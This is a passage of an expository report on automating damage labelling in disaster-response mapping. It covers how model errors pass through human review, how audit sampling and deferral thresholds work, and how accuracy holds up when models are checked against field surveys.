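# Automating One Step of a Human-Supervised Process: Errors, Oversight and Responsibility

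## What it means to hand one step of a process to a model

In partial automation, a machine does one part of a longer piece of work and people do the rest. The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US aviation regulator's design guidance, defines automation as a device or system independently accomplishing a function that a human used to carry out. In this report, the system is a machine-learning model, a program that has learned from labelled examples to produce an output such as "damaged" or "intact" for new inputs. Hospitals use such models to read scans, and offices use them to process documents. This division of work raises questions about what happens to the model's errors, whether people at later steps notice them, and who is responsible for the result.

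### The damage-mapping chain

Disaster response is one example. After a hurricane or an earthquake, satellites, aircraft or drones collect images of the affected area. A person or program outlines the buildings in the images. Each building gets a damage label, and the labels go into a map with counts for each neighbourhood. Emergency managers use the map to choose which areas to inspect, and relief agencies then allocate crews, shelter and money.

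People used to assess disaster damage almost entirely by hand. Manzini and Gottron, writing for Carnegie Mellon University, describe specialists who spent several days studying images or surveying streets, although managers had to work out in the first 72 hours where the damage was worst and which roads relief teams could still use. The US Federal Emergency Management Agency also aims to understand the full extent of a disaster's impacts within 72 hours, according to its *Geospatial Damage Assessment Outputs*. Drones have improved the images but made it harder to review them all. According to *Deploying Rapid Damage Assessments from sUAS Imagery for Disaster Response* (Manzini, Perali and Murphy, 2025), drone teams at recent disasters delivered between 47 and 369 gigabytes of imagery a day, more than the experts on the scene could look through.

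The same research group used a model in the damage assessment process for Hurricanes Debby and Helene in 2024. *Challenges and Research Directions from the Operational Use of a Machine Learning Damage Assessment System* (Manzini, Perali and colleagues, 2025) describes the steps. Crews from Florida State University flew the drones. Mapping software stitched the pictures into one image in which every pixel has a latitude and longitude. The building outlines came from existing datasets. The model then gave each outline a label on a standard damage scale, and software turned the labels into files and counts for emergency managers. The model took over the labelling, while people still flew the drones and made the decisions.

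The outlines are easy to overlook because they existed before the storm, but they can also come from a model. Oak Ridge National Laboratory, which supplies FEMA with outlines of more than 125 million US structures, used deep learning to build its dataset. A damage label may therefore depend on two automated steps, performed years apart by different organisations.

### Bounded steps and hand-offs

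A bounded step is a part of a process that takes a fixed input, produces a fixed kind of output and can do nothing else. Damage labelling is a good example because the model receives an image and a set of outlines, returns one label per outline and cannot dispatch an inspector or release a payment.

The kind of output matters more here than how complex the program is. The *Global Automation Atlas* (2026) classifies automated tasks first by their core output, with labels, scores, detections and forecasts in one class and plans, routes, schedules and allocations in another. By that test, a few lines of code that sort the labels and return an ordered list of streets to visit are planning rather than assessing, even if the labelling model is far more complex.

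A hand-off is the point where the output of one step becomes the input of the next, and steps that work well alone can fail there. At Dekle Beach in Florida, after Hurricane Helene, the building outlines did not line up with the drone image. When Manzini and colleagues corrected the outlines and ran the same model again, 39.1% of the labels differed. The hand-off from the model to managers also caused problems. The team first delivered its results as geographic data files, which managers without mapping software or a specialist could not easily read, so for Helene it added spreadsheets and PDFs with street addresses. Confining a model to one step limits what it can do directly, but a wrong label can still affect any later step that relies on it.

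### Who does the step, and who checks it

A step is fully automated when the model's output goes on to the next step without a person doing the work or checking each case. An analyst who labels the buildings with the model's suggestions on the screen, or approves the model's labels one at a time, is doing the step with the model's help. If the whole process were automated, a program would use the labels to pick the areas and send the aid, and no person would decide anything in between.

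A system can be more or less automated than its description suggests. Manzini and colleagues report that people inspected every output of the Florida model before it went to emergency managers, so the process was not fully automated, even though the model took only about 18 minutes to process 415 buildings. *HASTE* (Robinson, Ortiz and colleagues, 2026) describes a web platform from Microsoft's AI for Good lab in which an analyst labels a handful of buildings and a small classifier then scores every other building in the scene within seconds. The analyst watches the scores change and can add labels until the map looks right. Most buildings still get a label that no person has checked individually, and for those buildings the step is fully automated.

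"Human in the loop" is commonly used for both arrangements, so the phrase barely helps to tell them apart. The share of cases that a person looks at is a more useful distinction. *Geospatial Damage Assessments (GDA) model*, an entry in the OECD's tool catalogue, reports that FEMA's own damage model cut the number of structures needing human review after Hurricane Ian from over one million to 77,000. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic body, has not vetted the entry. If the figures are right, people reviewed fewer than one structure in twelve.

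### Four stages, each with its own level

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) is the source of the usual vocabulary for these distinctions. It divides a task into the stages of acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying the decision out. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree, from fully manual to fully automatic.

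The accompanying scale has ten levels. At level 1 the person does everything. *Discovering the Sweet Spot of Human-Computer Configurations* (2019) describes the next levels, where the computer first offers a complete set of options and then narrows them to a few. At level 4 it suggests one option, as when a cockpit warning calls out "pull up!" but the pilot must carry out the manoeuvre. At level 10 the computer acts without the person. *Human-AI communication for human-human communication* (2022) applies the scale to a tool for executive coaches that watches a client's posture and gestures and marks unusual moments. The tool is at level 10 for acquiring and analysing information and at level 1 for the two later stages, because the coach alone decides what a marked moment means and whether to ask about it.

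Damage mapping has much the same shape, although people do more of the acquiring.

| Link in the chain | Stage | Who or what usually performs it |
|---|---|---|
| Collect images | Acquiring information | Drone crews and satellite operators, with stitching software |
| Outline buildings | Analysing information | An existing dataset, often built with a model |
| Label damage | Analysing information | The model, with or without a check of each case |
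| Add labels into a map | Analysing information | Software |
| Choose areas to inspect | Selecting a decision | Emergency managers |
| Allocate aid | Selecting a decision and carrying it out | Relief agencies |

Analysing and deciding are less distinct in practice than in the table. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) describes systems that perform only the analysis and leave the choice of action to a person, who may use the automated analysis as one possible source among several for their own. This fits a manager who also has phone calls from the fire service and a helicopter crew's account. A manager who has only the map and sends teams wherever the damage looks densest still formally makes the decision, but the map's labels determine where the teams go.

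Some research supports automating analysis but leaving decisions to people. *Towards a criteria-based approach to selecting human-AI interaction mode* (2024) draws on earlier reviews to conclude that automating information acquisition, analysis or action generally brings more benefits, causes fewer problems and is more readily accepted than automating decisions. It also finds that complex tasks are less suited to full automation. Higher levels of automation have drawbacks at any stage. *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* (2025) cites research in which more automation reduced people's workload but left them less aware of the situation and more likely to miss a system failure.

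Researchers dispute how far the four-stage model predicts anything. *Discovering the Sweet Spot* reports an objection from Dekker and Woods, who argue that lists of levels encourage designers to treat automation as substitution, as if a machine could take over one task in a fixed workflow and leave everything else unchanged. Parasuraman and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection, writing that automation changes human activity as well as replacing it, and can impose new demands for coordination. In a later exchange about the evidence, Jamieson and Skraaning agree with a fellow researcher that models of this kind may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. The four stages are a good way to identify which part of the work a model has taken over, but a much weaker guide to how the people around it will behave.

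### What justifies trust in a step

Trusting a model with a step means passing on its output without redoing the work. People may do this with or without good reason. When Manzini and colleagues trained 91 disaster practitioners to use the Florida system, only one audience question concerned how well the model performed. The practitioners wanted to know whether the outputs would fit their existing workflows and data products. This compatibility matters because the outputs must be usable, but it doesn't show whether the labels are correct.

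The obvious justification for handing a step to a model is its accuracy measured under the conditions of use, and accuracy depends heavily on those conditions. In Jamaica after Hurricane Melissa in 2025, one HASTE workflow found an estimated 96% of the damaged buildings in Black River using satellite images, but 76% in the parish of St. Elizabeth using aerial images. A user who expected the Black River figure to hold elsewhere would have badly overestimated the share of damaged buildings found a short distance away.

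To trust a model's output, people also need to know its limits, because some failures occur however well the model performs its step. Robinson and colleagues call their maps "prioritization aids" and list what the maps leave out: damage inside a building whose roof is intact, anything under cloud, and buildings missing from the outline data.

Finally, someone needs a way to notice when the model fails during use. HASTE lets an analyst draw a sample of buildings, label them by eye and compare the results with the model's. The software then reports the error rates and a 95% confidence interval for the total number of damaged buildings. This check is limited because the analyst looks at the same image as the model and cannot see under the roof either. People sometimes notice failures less formally. The Florida researchers withheld one set of labels from Dekle Beach because they judged the output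 invalid after the field team had sent a reduced-resolution image to save transmission time. When they later ran the model on the full-resolution image, 82.6% of the labels disagreed with the withheld ones. Emergency managers would have struggled to spot the problem from the finished map.

### Measuring the errors

A model that sorts buildings into damaged and intact can make two kinds of error. A missed case, or false negative, is a damaged building that it fails to flag. A false alarm, or false positive, is an intact building that it flags. Sensitivity, or recall, is the share of damaged buildings that the model flags. Specificity is the share of intact buildings that it leaves unflagged. Precision is the share of flagged buildings that are damaged.

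The counts in this table are invented, but they are based on measured rates. Robinson and colleagues report that an outside check by Ramachandran, Yadav and Schroeder (2025) found a sensitivity of 43% and a specificity of 94% for health facilities on a map the lab made after the 2023 earthquakes in Turkey. Suppose a model with those rates labels 1,000 buildings, of which 100 are damaged.

| | Damaged | Intact | Total |
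|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 43 | 54 | 97 |
| Not flagged | 57 | 846 | 903 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is 43 out of 100 and specificity is 846 out of 900. Precision is 43 out of 97, or 44%, so an inspector who visits every flagged building finds damage at fewer than half of them. The 57 damaged buildings the model missed are among the 903 unflagged ones, so a reviewer who opens only flagged cases never sees them.

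Overall accuracy, the share of all labels that are correct, is 88.9%. A model that flagged nothing would score 90%. When damage is rare, accuracy can be high even if the model misses most or all of the damage.

Precision also depends on how much damage there is, so a figure measured in a heavily damaged town is a poor guide to precision in a lightly damaged one. In a district where 500 of 1,000 buildings are damaged, the same model would flag 215 of the damaged buildings and raise 30 false alarms. Its precision would double to 88% with no change in sensitivity or specificity.

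### Responsibility, accountability and liability

If the map shows a street of collapsed houses as intact and inspectors reach it four days late, people will ask who was at fault, who must explain and who must pay, and the answer to each question may be a different party.

Responsibility means having a duty over an outcome, or deserving blame or credit for it. The emergency manager who set the order of inspections had a duty to do so carefully, and is responsible for relying on a map without asking what it might leave out. Accountability means having to explain an outcome to someone who can impose consequences. The head of the agency may have to tell a legislative committee why the street was inspected late, even if she never saw the map. Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm or bear a penalty. A court might order the mapping contractor to pay damages for skipping a check that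 its contract required.

The OECD's *Accountability (Principle 1.5)* notes that the three words carry different meanings across languages and cultures, and that "responsibility" can refer simply to a causal link between an actor and an outcome. The narrower sense is more useful for divided work, because identifying causes does not establish who had a duty to prevent the outcome. The drone crew, the outline dataset and the model all helped to cause the late inspection, whichever of the parties involved had a duty to prevent it.

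For accountability, the OECD says that those who develop, deploy or operate an AI system should keep its datasets, processes and decisions traceable, so that others can analyse its outputs and get answers to their questions. For a damage map, that means recording which image, outlines and model version produced each label, and who released the result. If the Dekle Beach labels had been released, an investigator would have needed that record to learn that the model had worked from a reduced image.

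## How an error in the automated step reaches the final decision

A wrong label does harm only if somebody acts on it. The Florida team withheld the Dekle Beach labels, so no emergency manager sent a crew to the wrong street because of them. The expected harm from an automated step is therefore the model's error rate, multiplied by the share of those errors that people later in the process miss, multiplied by the average harm from a missed error.

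Missed cases and false alarms need separate terms, because they occur at different rates and cost different amounts. For one building, the expected harm is

H = p(1 − s) · u · M + (1 − p)(1 − t) · v · F

where p is the share of buildings that are damaged, s is the model's sensitivity and t is its specificity. The letter u stands for the chance that a missed building stays missed, and v for the chance that a false alarm goes uncorrected. M is the cost of an uncaught miss and F the cost of an uncaught false alarm.

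False alarms tend to be discovered when an inspector drives to a flagged house and finds it intact. This wastes a trip but corrects the label. No inspector is sent to a damaged house that was not flagged, so that error can last until a resident calls or a survey team happens to walk the street.

### Ten thousand buildings

Suppose a disaster damaged 1,000 of a city's 10,000 buildings, the same 10% share as in the earlier example. At the rates from the Turkish health-facility check (43% sensitivity and 94% specificity), the model would flag 970 buildings, of which 430 are damaged and 540 are intact. It would miss the other 570 damaged buildings.

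A reviewer who never makes a mistake would clear all 540 false alarms among the 970 flags, so v would fall to zero. Because she reviews only flagged buildings, u would stay at 1 and all 570 missed buildings would remain missed.

The value of this review depends on which error does more harm. Suppose a missed building does 20 times as much harm as a wasted visit. If a wasted visit counts as one unit of harm, the unreviewed map causes 570 × 20 + 540, or 11,940 units, and the perfectly reviewed map causes 11,400. Perfect review of 970 buildings therefore removes less than 5% of the harm. If the ratio is reversed, perhaps because a flag triggers an expensive payment, the same review cuts the harm from 11,370 to 570, or by 95%.

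Reviewers also overrule the model when it is right, which the formula does not account for. If the reviewer dismisses one in ten true flags, she adds 43 missed buildings to the 570.

A manager can't detect these errors from the total on the map. The model flagged 970 buildings and the true number is 1,000, so the count will seem accurate when compared with an outside estimate. The two numbers are close only because the 540 false alarms happen to offset most of the 570 misses. They diverge when the share of damaged buildings changes, as in these three districts of 10,000 buildings each.

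| Share damaged | Damaged buildings | Buildings flagged | Damaged buildings missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 637 | 57 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 970 | 570 |
| 50% | 5,000 | 2,450 | 2,850 |

The flags put the districts in the right order, but they show a fiftyfold difference in damage as less than fourfold. An agency that divided its aid in proportion to the flags would give the worst-hit district 60% of the aid, although that district has 82% of the damaged buildings.

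### Sampling the unflagged buildings

Examining all 9,030 unflagged buildings would find the damaged ones that were missed, but it would also take up most of the time that automation saves. An audit sample, in which someone examines unflagged buildings chosen at random, takes less work. About 6.3% of the unflagged buildings are damaged (570 out of 9,030), so a sample of 300 should contain about 19 damaged ones.

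Finding those 19 buildings does little for the other 551, but the sample lets a manager estimate how many the map missed. With 19 damaged buildings in 300, the 95% confidence interval for the share is roughly 4% to 10%, or between 370 and 870 missed buildings. A manager who knows this can ask for a lower flagging threshold, send people to check the unflagged streets, or at least stop treating "not flagged" as "safe". After Hurricane Melissa, Robinson and colleagues similarly used validation samples to estimate that 31,000 buildings were damaged in the Black River area, with a 95% interval of 26,000 to 37,000.

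The analyst has to choose the unflagged buildings at random. An analyst who picks ones next to flagged buildings will probably find more damage than is typical, and can't scale the result up to the whole city.

If a random sample of n cases contains no errors, the upper end of the 95% interval for the error rate is about 3/n. *Missing data as data* credits this rule, known as the rule of three, to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. When the true error rate is r, the chance of drawing n cases without an error is (1 − r)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when r is close to 3/n. If 300 buildings sampled from the 9,030 the model left unflagged are all undamaged, the limit is 1%, so up to about 90 of the 9,030 could still be damaged. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take a sample of 3,000 undamaged buildings, about a third of those left unflagged.

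Drug-safety researchers use the same rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule also works for subgroups, where n is the size of the subgroup. If only 30 of the 300 sampled buildings are in one neighbourhood, the limit for that neighbourhood is 10%, even if no errors were found in the whole sample. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thorough the detection methods were before drawing conclusions from a count of zero. This matters a great deal for a damage map, because the person checking the sample, like the analyst using HASTE, often has only the model's own picture to go by.

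### Two checks on the same image

Suppose the model misses 57% of damaged buildings and a human reader of the same image, working alone, misses 20%. If their errors were independent, both would miss the same building 11.4% of the time (57% of 20%), or 114 out of 1,000 damaged buildings.

The reader's errors are independent of the model's only if the reader does as well on the buildings the model missed as on the rest. That's unlikely when both use the same image. Suppose the reader's 200 misses are all buildings with cracked columns under an intact roof. The image doesn't show the columns, so those 200 are also among the model's 570 misses. The two checks together then miss 200 buildings, rather than the 114 expected if their errors were independent. In the formula, u is 200 out of 570, or 35%, although the reader's overall miss rate is 20%. Adding more readers of the same image would not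 help find these buildings.

An audit that uses the same image can miss the same damage. If a third of the 570 missed buildings show no damage from above, an analyst who checks 300 unflagged buildings on the image will find about 13 damaged ones instead of 19, and will estimate that around 380 were missed in total. Her confidence interval accounts for sampling error but not for damage that the image doesn't show.

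In the Turkish check, Ramachandran, Yadav and Schroeder (2025), in *Implementation of remote-sensing models to identify post-disaster health facility damage*, judged damage to hospitals from satellite images and damage to dialysis centres from ground data. The Microsoft map found all three damaged hospitals and none of the four damaged dialysis centres. Seven buildings are too few to prove much, and the researchers think the gap arose because the hospitals were larger and stood further from their neighbours. But the same pattern would also appear if the map and the reading of satellite images missed the same damage to hospitals.

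Comparing images taken from different views helps more than having another person read the same image. *Now you see it, Now you don't* (2025) compared damage labels made from drone and satellite images of the same buildings and found that more than 29% disagreed. A disagreement identifies a building that deserves a closer look, although it doesn't show which label is right. After the 2026 earthquakes in Venezuela, Robinson and colleagues marked buildings as uncertain where overlapping satellite scenes disagreed, so that people could review them later.

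Drones and satellites see buildings only from above, but an inspector on a field visit can go inside, see the columns, and notice a house that the outline data left out. Visits are slow, so it makes sense to use some of them to check a random subset of unflagged buildings, including ones that an analyst has already called intact. If inspectors visit only the buildings flagged on the map, they will find its false alarms but almost none of the damage it missed.

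### Letting the model pass on uncertain cases

Audits estimate how many errors got through. To stop some of them earlier, a model can defer uncertain cases to a person instead of labelling them. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) traces the idea to work by Chow and Hellman in 1970.

Under Chow's rule, a model defers to a person when deferring has a lower expected loss than using its own label. A wrong label has a loss of 1, a correct label has a loss of 0, and a referral has a loss of c. If the model's most likely label has probability q of being right, using it has an expected loss of 1 − q, so the model defers when 1 − q is greater than c. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) works through the case of two labels with c = 0.2. With these values, a model that assesses building damage marks a building as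 damaged if the probability of damage is above 80%, marks it as intact if the probability is below 20%, and defers anything in between. Only the range matters, so 88% and 96% lead to the same label. If c is 0.5 or more, the model never defers, because the more likely of two labels is right at least half the time.

In damage mapping, misses and false alarms are rarely equally harmful, and this difference moves the thresholds. In the earlier example, a miss carries a penalty of 20 and a false alarm a penalty of 1. Marking a building as intact then has an expected penalty of 20 times its probability of damage, and marking it as damaged has an expected penalty of 1 minus that probability. If referring a building to a person carries a penalty of 0.5, the model should defer whenever both expected penalties exceed 0.5, which happens when the probability of damage is between 2.5% and 50%. A building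 with a 5% chance of damage now goes to a person, though the equal-penalty rule would have passed it as intact.

With such a wide band, the model can refer many cases to people. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) describes the usual way to choose a threshold, which is to plot the error rate on the cases the model decides itself against the share it refers. The curve shows how many errors each extra referral avoids, but the choice also depends on how many analysts the agency has available, for example on the second day after a hurricane.

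Chow's rule also assumes that the person who receives the case is always right, as *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) points out. If she is wrong 15% of the time, the expected loss from a referral with c = 0.2 is 0.35, and the model should defer only when its confidence is below 65%. Her error rate on deferred cases may well be higher than her average, because a blurred roof is hard for her too, and a clearer image would help her more than the one the model used.

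The more serious failure is a wrong prediction made with high confidence. Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish ambiguous cases, such as a roof half hidden by a tarpaulin, from novel ones, which look unlike anything in the training data. Confidence scores can work well for ambiguous cases, but on an unfamiliar type of building a model may extrapolate badly and still report a high probability. *DamageArbiter* (2026), which studies damage labels from street-level photographs, treats these overconfident errors as especially harmful because they show false certainty. A rule that defers only low-confidence cases will miss all of them.

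*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested models that read satellite and aerial data. It had each model abstain on the 10% of cases where it was least confident, then made the test images increasingly unlike the training images. On clean images, the models were more often correct when they were more confident. As the images changed, the gain in accuracy from abstaining shrank to zero, and for the most overconfident models, abstaining lowered accuracy. On average, 9.9% of the test samples were confident errors of the kind that abstention ought to catch. The figure was higher for models pretrained on Earth-observation data (14%) than for models pretrained on ordinary images (6%).

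Images from a new disaster are especially likely to differ from the training data. One remedy is a separate filter that compares each image with the training set before the model labels it. Hendrickx and colleagues describe such filters as simple to add to an existing model, but often less effective because they ignore what the model does with the image. Random audit samples also help because they are drawn regardless of the model's confidence, so they can include buildings it labeled with high confidence.

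### Why one automated step becomes several

So far the AI system has done one step, with people doing the steps before and after it. Economic theory suggests that this arrangement may not last. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models a firm that must complete a sequence of steps using as little of its workers' time as possible. A worker can do a step by hand, or let an AI system do it and check the result. The firm can also give the AI several consecutive steps and have a worker check only the output of the last one. The paper calls this a chain, and every step in it before the last is fully automated.

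If an attempt fails, the worker tries again until it succeeds. The expected cost of a chain is therefore the time needed to check its last step once, divided by the probability that every step succeeds:

cost of a chain = checking time for the last step ÷ (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ)

Each q is the AI's chance of success at one step. Giving the AI another step lowers the product in the denominator, so the worker needs more attempts on average. But it adds no new check, and it removes whatever time people would have spent on that step.

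One of the paper's numerical examples shows how far this can go.

| Step | Time by hand | Time to check one AI attempt | AI success rate | Cheapest way to do it alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 25 | 95% | By hand, 25 |
| 2 | 6 | 3.5 | 30% | By hand, 6 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 90% | AI with a check, 4.4 |

Choosing the method that uses the least worker time for each step separately takes 35.4 units of that time. Giving all three steps to the AI and checking only the third takes 4 ÷ (0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9), or 15.6 units. The firm saves more than half of its workers' time by automating a step at which the AI fails 70% of the time.

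Step 2 is included in the AI chain because of step 1. Chaining only steps 2 and 3 would cost 14.8, while doing step 2 by hand and checking the AI on step 3 would cost 10.4, so on those numbers a person should keep step 2. But step 1 is expensive to do by hand, and the AI is very reliable at it. Extending the chain back to step 1 adds less than 1 to the chain's cost and saves 25, but the chain can reach step 1 only through step 2.

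The order of the work matters for the same reason. Demirer and colleagues give an example with two steps that suit AI and two that don't. The cheapest plan uses no AI when the two kinds alternate, but when the suitable steps are side by side, the firm has the AI do both in a row and checks its output once. Improving the AI can also change the division of work suddenly. In a two-step example, over a wide range of AI quality, a worker does the first step by hand and checks the AI's output on the second. Past a threshold, the firm gives the AI both steps, and the worker still checks only the second. A modest model upgrade could therefore take people out of a step they had kept doing through several earlier upgrades.

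The evidence for this is suggestive. The researchers combined a US database of occupational tasks with records of what people use Anthropic's Claude for. Tasks done with AI came in runs averaging 1.45 tasks, longer than in random reshufflings of the same data. With controls for the type of occupation or activity, a task was 4 to 6 percentage points more likely to involve AI if the task next to it did. A language model supplied the task order, but runs were also longer than chance would produce in a second dataset, where practitioners had recorded the order. The researchers stress that these are correlations. The analysis also counts checked and unchecked AI use together, so it is stronger evidence that AI use clusters than that checks disappear.

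For damage mapping, the theory's weakest assumption is that the worker always recognises a failed attempt and tries again, so that failure wastes only time. Suppose she accepts one in ten bad outputs and never rejects a good one. If she checks step 3 alone, about 1% of the outputs she accepts are wrong. If she checks the whole three-step chain, 22% are wrong. She checks just as well as before, but only 26% of the chain's attempts are good, so she sees far more bad outputs. A firm that counts only her time would still see a saving.

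The person checking the output may also become worse at it. Demirer and colleagues assume that reviewing a chain takes no longer than reviewing its last step and requires only the skill to judge the final output. They suggest that a firm might eventually hire a single, possibly less skilled worker to do this. In a damage-mapping office, the step after labelling and counting is to rank streets for inspection. Once a manager is checking the ranked list, a separate check of the labels can look like duplicated effort, and dropping it leaves the labelling fully automated. The software would then also be ranking the streets, which is part of choosing where to inspect. The manager could remove a street she knew was undamaged, but she would have no reason to add one the model had missed.

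## How accurate automated damage maps are when checked

The error rates in the last section's examples came from one check of 38 health facilities in Turkey. Other checks of automated damage maps have produced very different rates, partly because models do better in some disasters than in others and partly because checkers compare the maps with different evidence. Comparing a map with an inspector's findings at the building is a much harder test than comparing it with a second look at the image it was made from.

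### How a damage model learns

Most damage models learn from examples that people have labelled. *xBD* (Gupta, Hosfelt and colleagues, 2019) is still one of the most widely used collections. It contains satellite images of places before and after 19 disasters, including hurricanes, wildfires, earthquakes and floods. Annotators outlined every building on the earlier image, laid the outlines over the later one and gave each building one of four damage levels.

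| Level | What the annotator looks for |
|---|---|
| No damage | No water, burn marks or damage to the roof or structure |
| Minor damage | Partial burning, cracks, missing pieces of roof, or water around the building |
| Major damage | Partial collapse of a wall or roof, or water or mud all around the building |
| Destroyed | Complete collapse, scorching, water or mud over the building, or no building left |

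A developer trains a model on the image pairs and their labels, then tests it on images not used in training. Across the whole collection, about 76% of the buildings assigned a damage level are undamaged, so overall accuracy is a poor measure here too.

For floods, the scale mostly describes the ground around the house. *Neighbourhood shortcuts in building damage assessment from very-high-resolution satellite imagery* (2026) notes that this makes the neighbourhood part of the label. A model could therefore score well on flooded towns by recognising water, without learning anything about the state of the walls.

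Experts from FEMA, NASA and the California Air National Guard reviewed random samples of the labels and found that 2–3% were wrong. This low rate mainly shows that people applied the scale consistently to the images. Gupta and colleagues warn that the scale can't be as precise as one for in-person inspections. *Now you see it, Now you don't* identified 11 datasets for training damage models on aerial or satellite images, and all of them share this limitation because their labels come from the images alone.

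### Why models do worse on a new disaster

The standard xBD test is easier than real use. *A simple, strong baseline for building damage detection on the xBD dataset* (2024) notes that the test images come from disasters that are also in the training data. The model has already learned from the same event, often with similar buildings and damage. When an agency uses the model after a new disaster, it won't have been trained on images of that event.

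*Quantum-Grassmann-Plucker Token Mixing for Deep Learning-Based Post-Disaster Damage Assessment* (2026) tested classifiers on a tornado in Tuscaloosa, Alabama, that was not in the training data. A standard classifier correctly labelled 84.5% of undamaged buildings in disasters represented in its training data but only 56.7% in Tuscaloosa, where it labelled about a third of them "minor damage". The best alternative in the paper reached 68.3% there. At the standard classifier's Tuscaloosa rate, a city with 9,000 undamaged buildings would have about 3,900 false alarms.

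In another test, the baseline model was poor at identifying severe damage. *Improved MambdaBDA Framework for Robust Building Damage Assessment Across Disaster Domains* (2026) took models trained on xBD and tested them on images of the 2023 Turkish earthquake. It reports F1 scores, which combine precision and sensitivity and are low if either is low. The baseline model scored 84 out of 100 for locating buildings and 97 for labelling undamaged ones, but 18 for labelling the most severe level of damage.

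A 2026 competition, described in *Advancing All-Weather Building Damage Mapping to the Instance Level* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026), tested many more models. Teams received an ordinary satellite image from before each disaster and a radar image from after it, because radar works through cloud and at night. Their models had to find, outline and label every building. On familiar disasters, the best score was 0.513 on a scale from 0 to 1. The organisers then tested the models on two 2025 disasters that were absent from the training data, a wildfire in California and a hurricane in Jamaica. The team that had scored 0.513 fell to 0.069, and the winner scored 0.182.

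Every team that took part in both rounds did worse in the second. Their rankings also changed a great deal (rank correlation 0.35), so an agency choosing a model by its results on past disasters could easily have picked a poor one. However, the scoring penalises badly drawn outlines as well as wrong damage labels, so the score of a system that starts with good outlines might drop less.

Damage varies between events. Most buildings in the competition's wildfire area were destroyed, while most in the hurricane area were damaged but standing. *BRIGHT* (2025), which describes the dataset behind the competition, found that the radar signal from damaged buildings also differed from place to place, possibly because of street layout, building materials and sensor angle.

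Models also learn patterns that have little to do with damage. In *Shortcut Learning in Geospatial Foundation Model Embeddings for Cross-Disaster Damage Assessment* (2026), event statistics, scene information and the number of buildings could predict how much damage an image tile contained. Pairing each "before" image with the correct "after" image helped only modestly, although the model is supposed to detect damage by comparing the two.

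Cioppa, Blua and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging*, still list new events and regions as an unsolved problem. They also report that rapid mapping services produce most of their maps by having people examine the images. Right after a disaster, a developer can't test several models and keep the best one, because there are no labelled buildings to test them on.

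### Training a model on the disaster itself

Robinson and colleagues built HASTE so that an analyst can create those labels and train a new model for each disaster. HASTE needs only an image from after the disaster, and it offers two methods.

In the slower method, the analyst draws patches on the image and labels each one as background, intact building or damaged building. HASTE trains a model on the patches and uses it to classify every pixel in the scene. It then calculates the share of pixels in each building outline that the model classified as damaged. One round of labelling, training and review takes one to two hours.

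In the faster method, a general-purpose vision model turns each building into a list of numbers describing its appearance. A small classifier learns from a handful of labelled buildings which numbers go with damage, then scores the whole scene. It can start with three labelled buildings, as long as they include both damaged and intact ones.

Robinson and colleagues tested the faster method on xBD, with the four damage levels reduced to damaged or intact. They measured how often a randomly chosen damaged building would get a higher score than a randomly chosen intact one, so guessing would score 0.5. With labels for 1% of the training buildings, a few dozen per disaster, the best versions scored 0.84. With 10% they scored 0.91, compared with 0.88 for a conventional network trained on all the labels. The researchers call these results preliminary, partly because the building outlines in xBD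 line up with the images better than they usually do in an emergency.

If the analyst trains the model on the new disaster, that disaster doesn't have to resemble an earlier one, but the model still can't learn to find damage that the image doesn't show.

### Checks against visits to the buildings

The best evidence for this approach comes from Rolling Fork, Mississippi, where a tornado struck in March 2023. Robinson, Fobi Nsutezo and colleagues (*Rapid building damage assessment workflow*, 2023) labelled 153 examples on a satellite image taken the next day and used them to train a model that scored 1,347 buildings. Red Cross workers recorded the damage at 909 addresses in the town, and the researchers matched 830 of these to a building outline.

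If "major damage" and "destroyed" both count as damaged, the map had a precision of 0.86 and a sensitivity of 0.80. About one in seven of the buildings it flagged as damaged were not, and it missed one damaged building in five. For destroyed buildings alone, sensitivity was 0.90.

The researchers had also checked the map against their own reading of the image for 250 random buildings, and found a precision of 0.96 and a sensitivity of 0.74. Average precision, which summarises performance across all thresholds for flagging a building, was 0.96 against the image readings and 0.81 against the Red Cross survey. The two checks used different samples and somewhat different definitions of damage, which may explain part of the gap. Still, someone who saw only the image-based check would have expected one false flag in 25. Rolling Fork is also a single small town, and a violent tornado tends to leave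 wreckage that is easy to see from above.

Sensitivity was much lower in the Turkish check, at 43%, but the check included only seven damaged facilities, and only the 13 dialysis centres had ground reports. Ramachandran and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 10% to 82% for sensitivity, which includes the 80% from Rolling Fork. Specificity was 94% across 31 undamaged facilities, with an interval of 79% to 99%.

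The researchers reviewed images of 50 facilities and found 11 where at least one of the two models they studied had misjudged the damage. Six of those 11 buildings appeared to be completely destroyed. Robinson and colleagues explain that their maps don't count rubble that falls outside a building's outline, so a collapsed building can appear less damaged than it is. In 13 of the 50 cases, the Microsoft outline had also merged several small buildings into one, which makes damage to any one of them look smaller. Microsoft had adjusted its model using labels from the affected cities, so local labels don't guarantee that a map will show most of the damage.

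Ramachandran and colleagues also compared the Microsoft map with one from Google. The Google map had the same sensitivity, 43%, and a specificity of 97%. Across 492 facilities, most of them pharmacies with no ground data, Microsoft's map flagged 51 and Google's flagged 21. The maps matched on about 91% of facilities, mostly because both left them unflagged. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.32, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. These figures imply that only about 13 facilities were flagged on both maps. An agency using the flags to plan visits would have gone to a largely different set of facilities depending on which map it used.

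### Checks against people reading the image

Ground surveys are slow, so most checks during a disaster response compare the map with what an analyst sees in the image. Robinson and colleagues report such checks for three of the four areas they mapped in Jamaica after Hurricane Melissa.

| Area | Imagery | Building outlines under cloud | Sensitivity | Precision | Estimated damaged buildings (95% interval) |
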